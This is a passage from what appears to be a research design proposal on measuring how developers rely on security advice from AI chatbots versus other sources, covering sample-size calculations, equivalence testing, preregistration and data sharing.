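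Any control variables should be measured before the task. The statistical model in the Gemini study controlled for workload, which participants rated afterwards. Paid Gemini users reported less workload than people without AI (33 against 41), so the tool may have reduced it. Adjusting for workload can hide part of the tool's effect or distort it, which is the other mistake Montgomery and colleagues warn against. Years of programming experience would be a safer control variable.

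### How many developers the experiment needs

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that it is 50% secure code with one source against 65% with another. For groups of equal size and one task each, the number of people per group is

n = (z1 + z2)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z1 is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z2 is 0.84. This gives

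n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 167

If the researchers compare the chatbot with each of the other three conditions in part one, they have three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to correct for this raises z1 to 2.39 and n to 223.

Giving each person four tasks reduces the number of people needed, but not to a quarter, because one person's results resemble each other. If the correlation between a person's results is 0.3, the multiplier is (1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 1.9 / 4, which gives about 106 people per group, or 424 for the four conditions. The 0.3 is a guess that a pilot should check. A correlation of 0.5 would require about 140 people per group. Rule-breaking also increases the number needed. If it shrinks the difference to 85% of its full size, 106 people per group becomes about 147.

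In part two, each person gets insecure advice on only two tasks, so the multiplier for b is (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65. With a single main comparison, between the chatbot and the plain thread, the study needs about 109 people per group. If money is short, these two groups should come first, because no earlier experiment has given developers the same security advice from both sources.

Most groups in earlier studies were much smaller. For studies with one yes-or-no result per person and a rate of 50% in one group, the table shows roughly how much higher the other group's rate would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

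| Experiment | People per group | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 10 | 47 points |
| Acar and colleagues | 13–14 | 43 points |
| Yardim and colleagues (freelancers) | 20 | 38 points |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 29 | 33 points |
| Perry and colleagues | 33 and 14 | 40 points |
| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* | 53 | 25 points |
| Proposed, before any adjustment | 167 | 15 points |

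Several of these teams gave each person more than one task or used a finer score, so they could detect somewhat smaller effects than their sample sizes alone would allow. The Gemini researchers did calculate in advance that they needed 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect, but they scored security for only the 138 whose code worked.

Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023), in *SoK*, found a power analysis of any kind in only 9.3% of 54 papers on developers and security. Twenty studies reported enough detail to calculate their power. On average, these studies had a 74% chance of detecting a large effect, a 46% chance of detecting a medium one and a 13% chance of detecting a small one.

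Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they find. With 20 people per group, a difference must be about 30 points to be significant. If the true difference is 15 points, any significant result in the right direction is at least twice the true size. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) examines whether it affects security research.

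Testing an interaction usually takes far more people. To test whether a security request changes the gap between the chatbot and web search by 15 points, part one would need four times as many people in those two groups, about 850 instead of 212. For a change of 7.5 points, it would need about 3,400. Part one can therefore estimate this interaction only roughly.

Part two has more statistical power because every participant sees both secure and insecure advice, so differences between people largely cancel out. Under the same assumptions, about 117 people per group would be enough to detect a 15-point difference in appropriate reliance. Groups of 120 would be large enough for both this comparison and the comparison of b.

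### Showing that two sources have the same effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that a source makes no difference. The Gemini paper reports no significant difference between free Gemini and no AI, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of earning a security point ran from 0.88 to 1.93. The data are therefore consistent with Gemini slightly lowering the odds or nearly doubling them.

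An equivalence test can show whether the difference between two sources of advice is small enough to be unimportant. Before the experiment, the researchers choose the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, such as 10 percentage points. They then test whether they can rule out both a difference above +10 and one below −10. They can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits. An interval from −4 to +7 would support equivalence, but one from −4 to +13 would be inconclusive.

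Showing that two sources differ by less than 10 points takes more people than detecting a 15-point difference. If the true difference is zero and about half the programs are secure, 80% power requires 428 people per group with one task each, or about 204 with four tasks each. For b, with two tasks each, it requires about 279. An experiment with 120 people per group could therefore detect a fairly large difference between sources, but probably couldn't show that the difference is under 10 points.

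Participants switching away from their assigned source is also a bigger problem when testing for equivalence, because it makes the groups more alike and a false claim of equivalence more likely. Researchers should claim equivalence only if the corrected estimate for people who follow their assignment also supports it.

### The plan and the published data

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. Without one, researchers have many ways to find a significant result. The four formats in part two make six pairs, and comparing each pair on four outcomes, using either all programs or only functional ones, gives 48 possible tests. If no source had any effect, two or three of these tests would be expected to give p < 0.05. Ortloff and colleagues found that 31 of 41 studies with statistical tests didn't correct any of their p-values for multiple testing, including the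 three studies with the most tests.

The plan should name the comparison of b between the chatbot and the plain thread as the main test, and label all other tests secondary or exploratory. It should also include the scoring list, the equivalence limits, how missing submissions will be handled, and the date or number of participants at which recruitment stops. Researchers who want to save money can plan an early look at the data with a stricter significance threshold, and stop if the difference is already clear.

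Researchers should publish enough data to score the programs again. A total of six points becomes hard to interpret once standards change, as they did when 10,000 rounds of PBKDF2 stopped being enough. The data should include each program, its hashing scheme, salt and number of rounds, and the advice the participant saw, with names and other personal details removed.

They should also publish the counts behind a and b for each task and source, along with participants' experience with AI. Readers can then put a newer model's s into the formula. If a is 0.9, b is 0.15 and 63% of the advice is secure, the formula predicts that about 62% of programs will be secure. If 90% of a later model's advice is secure, the prediction rises to about 83%. This assumes that developers treat the new model's advice as they treated the old one's, so it is worth repeating part two with a small new sample every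 few years.
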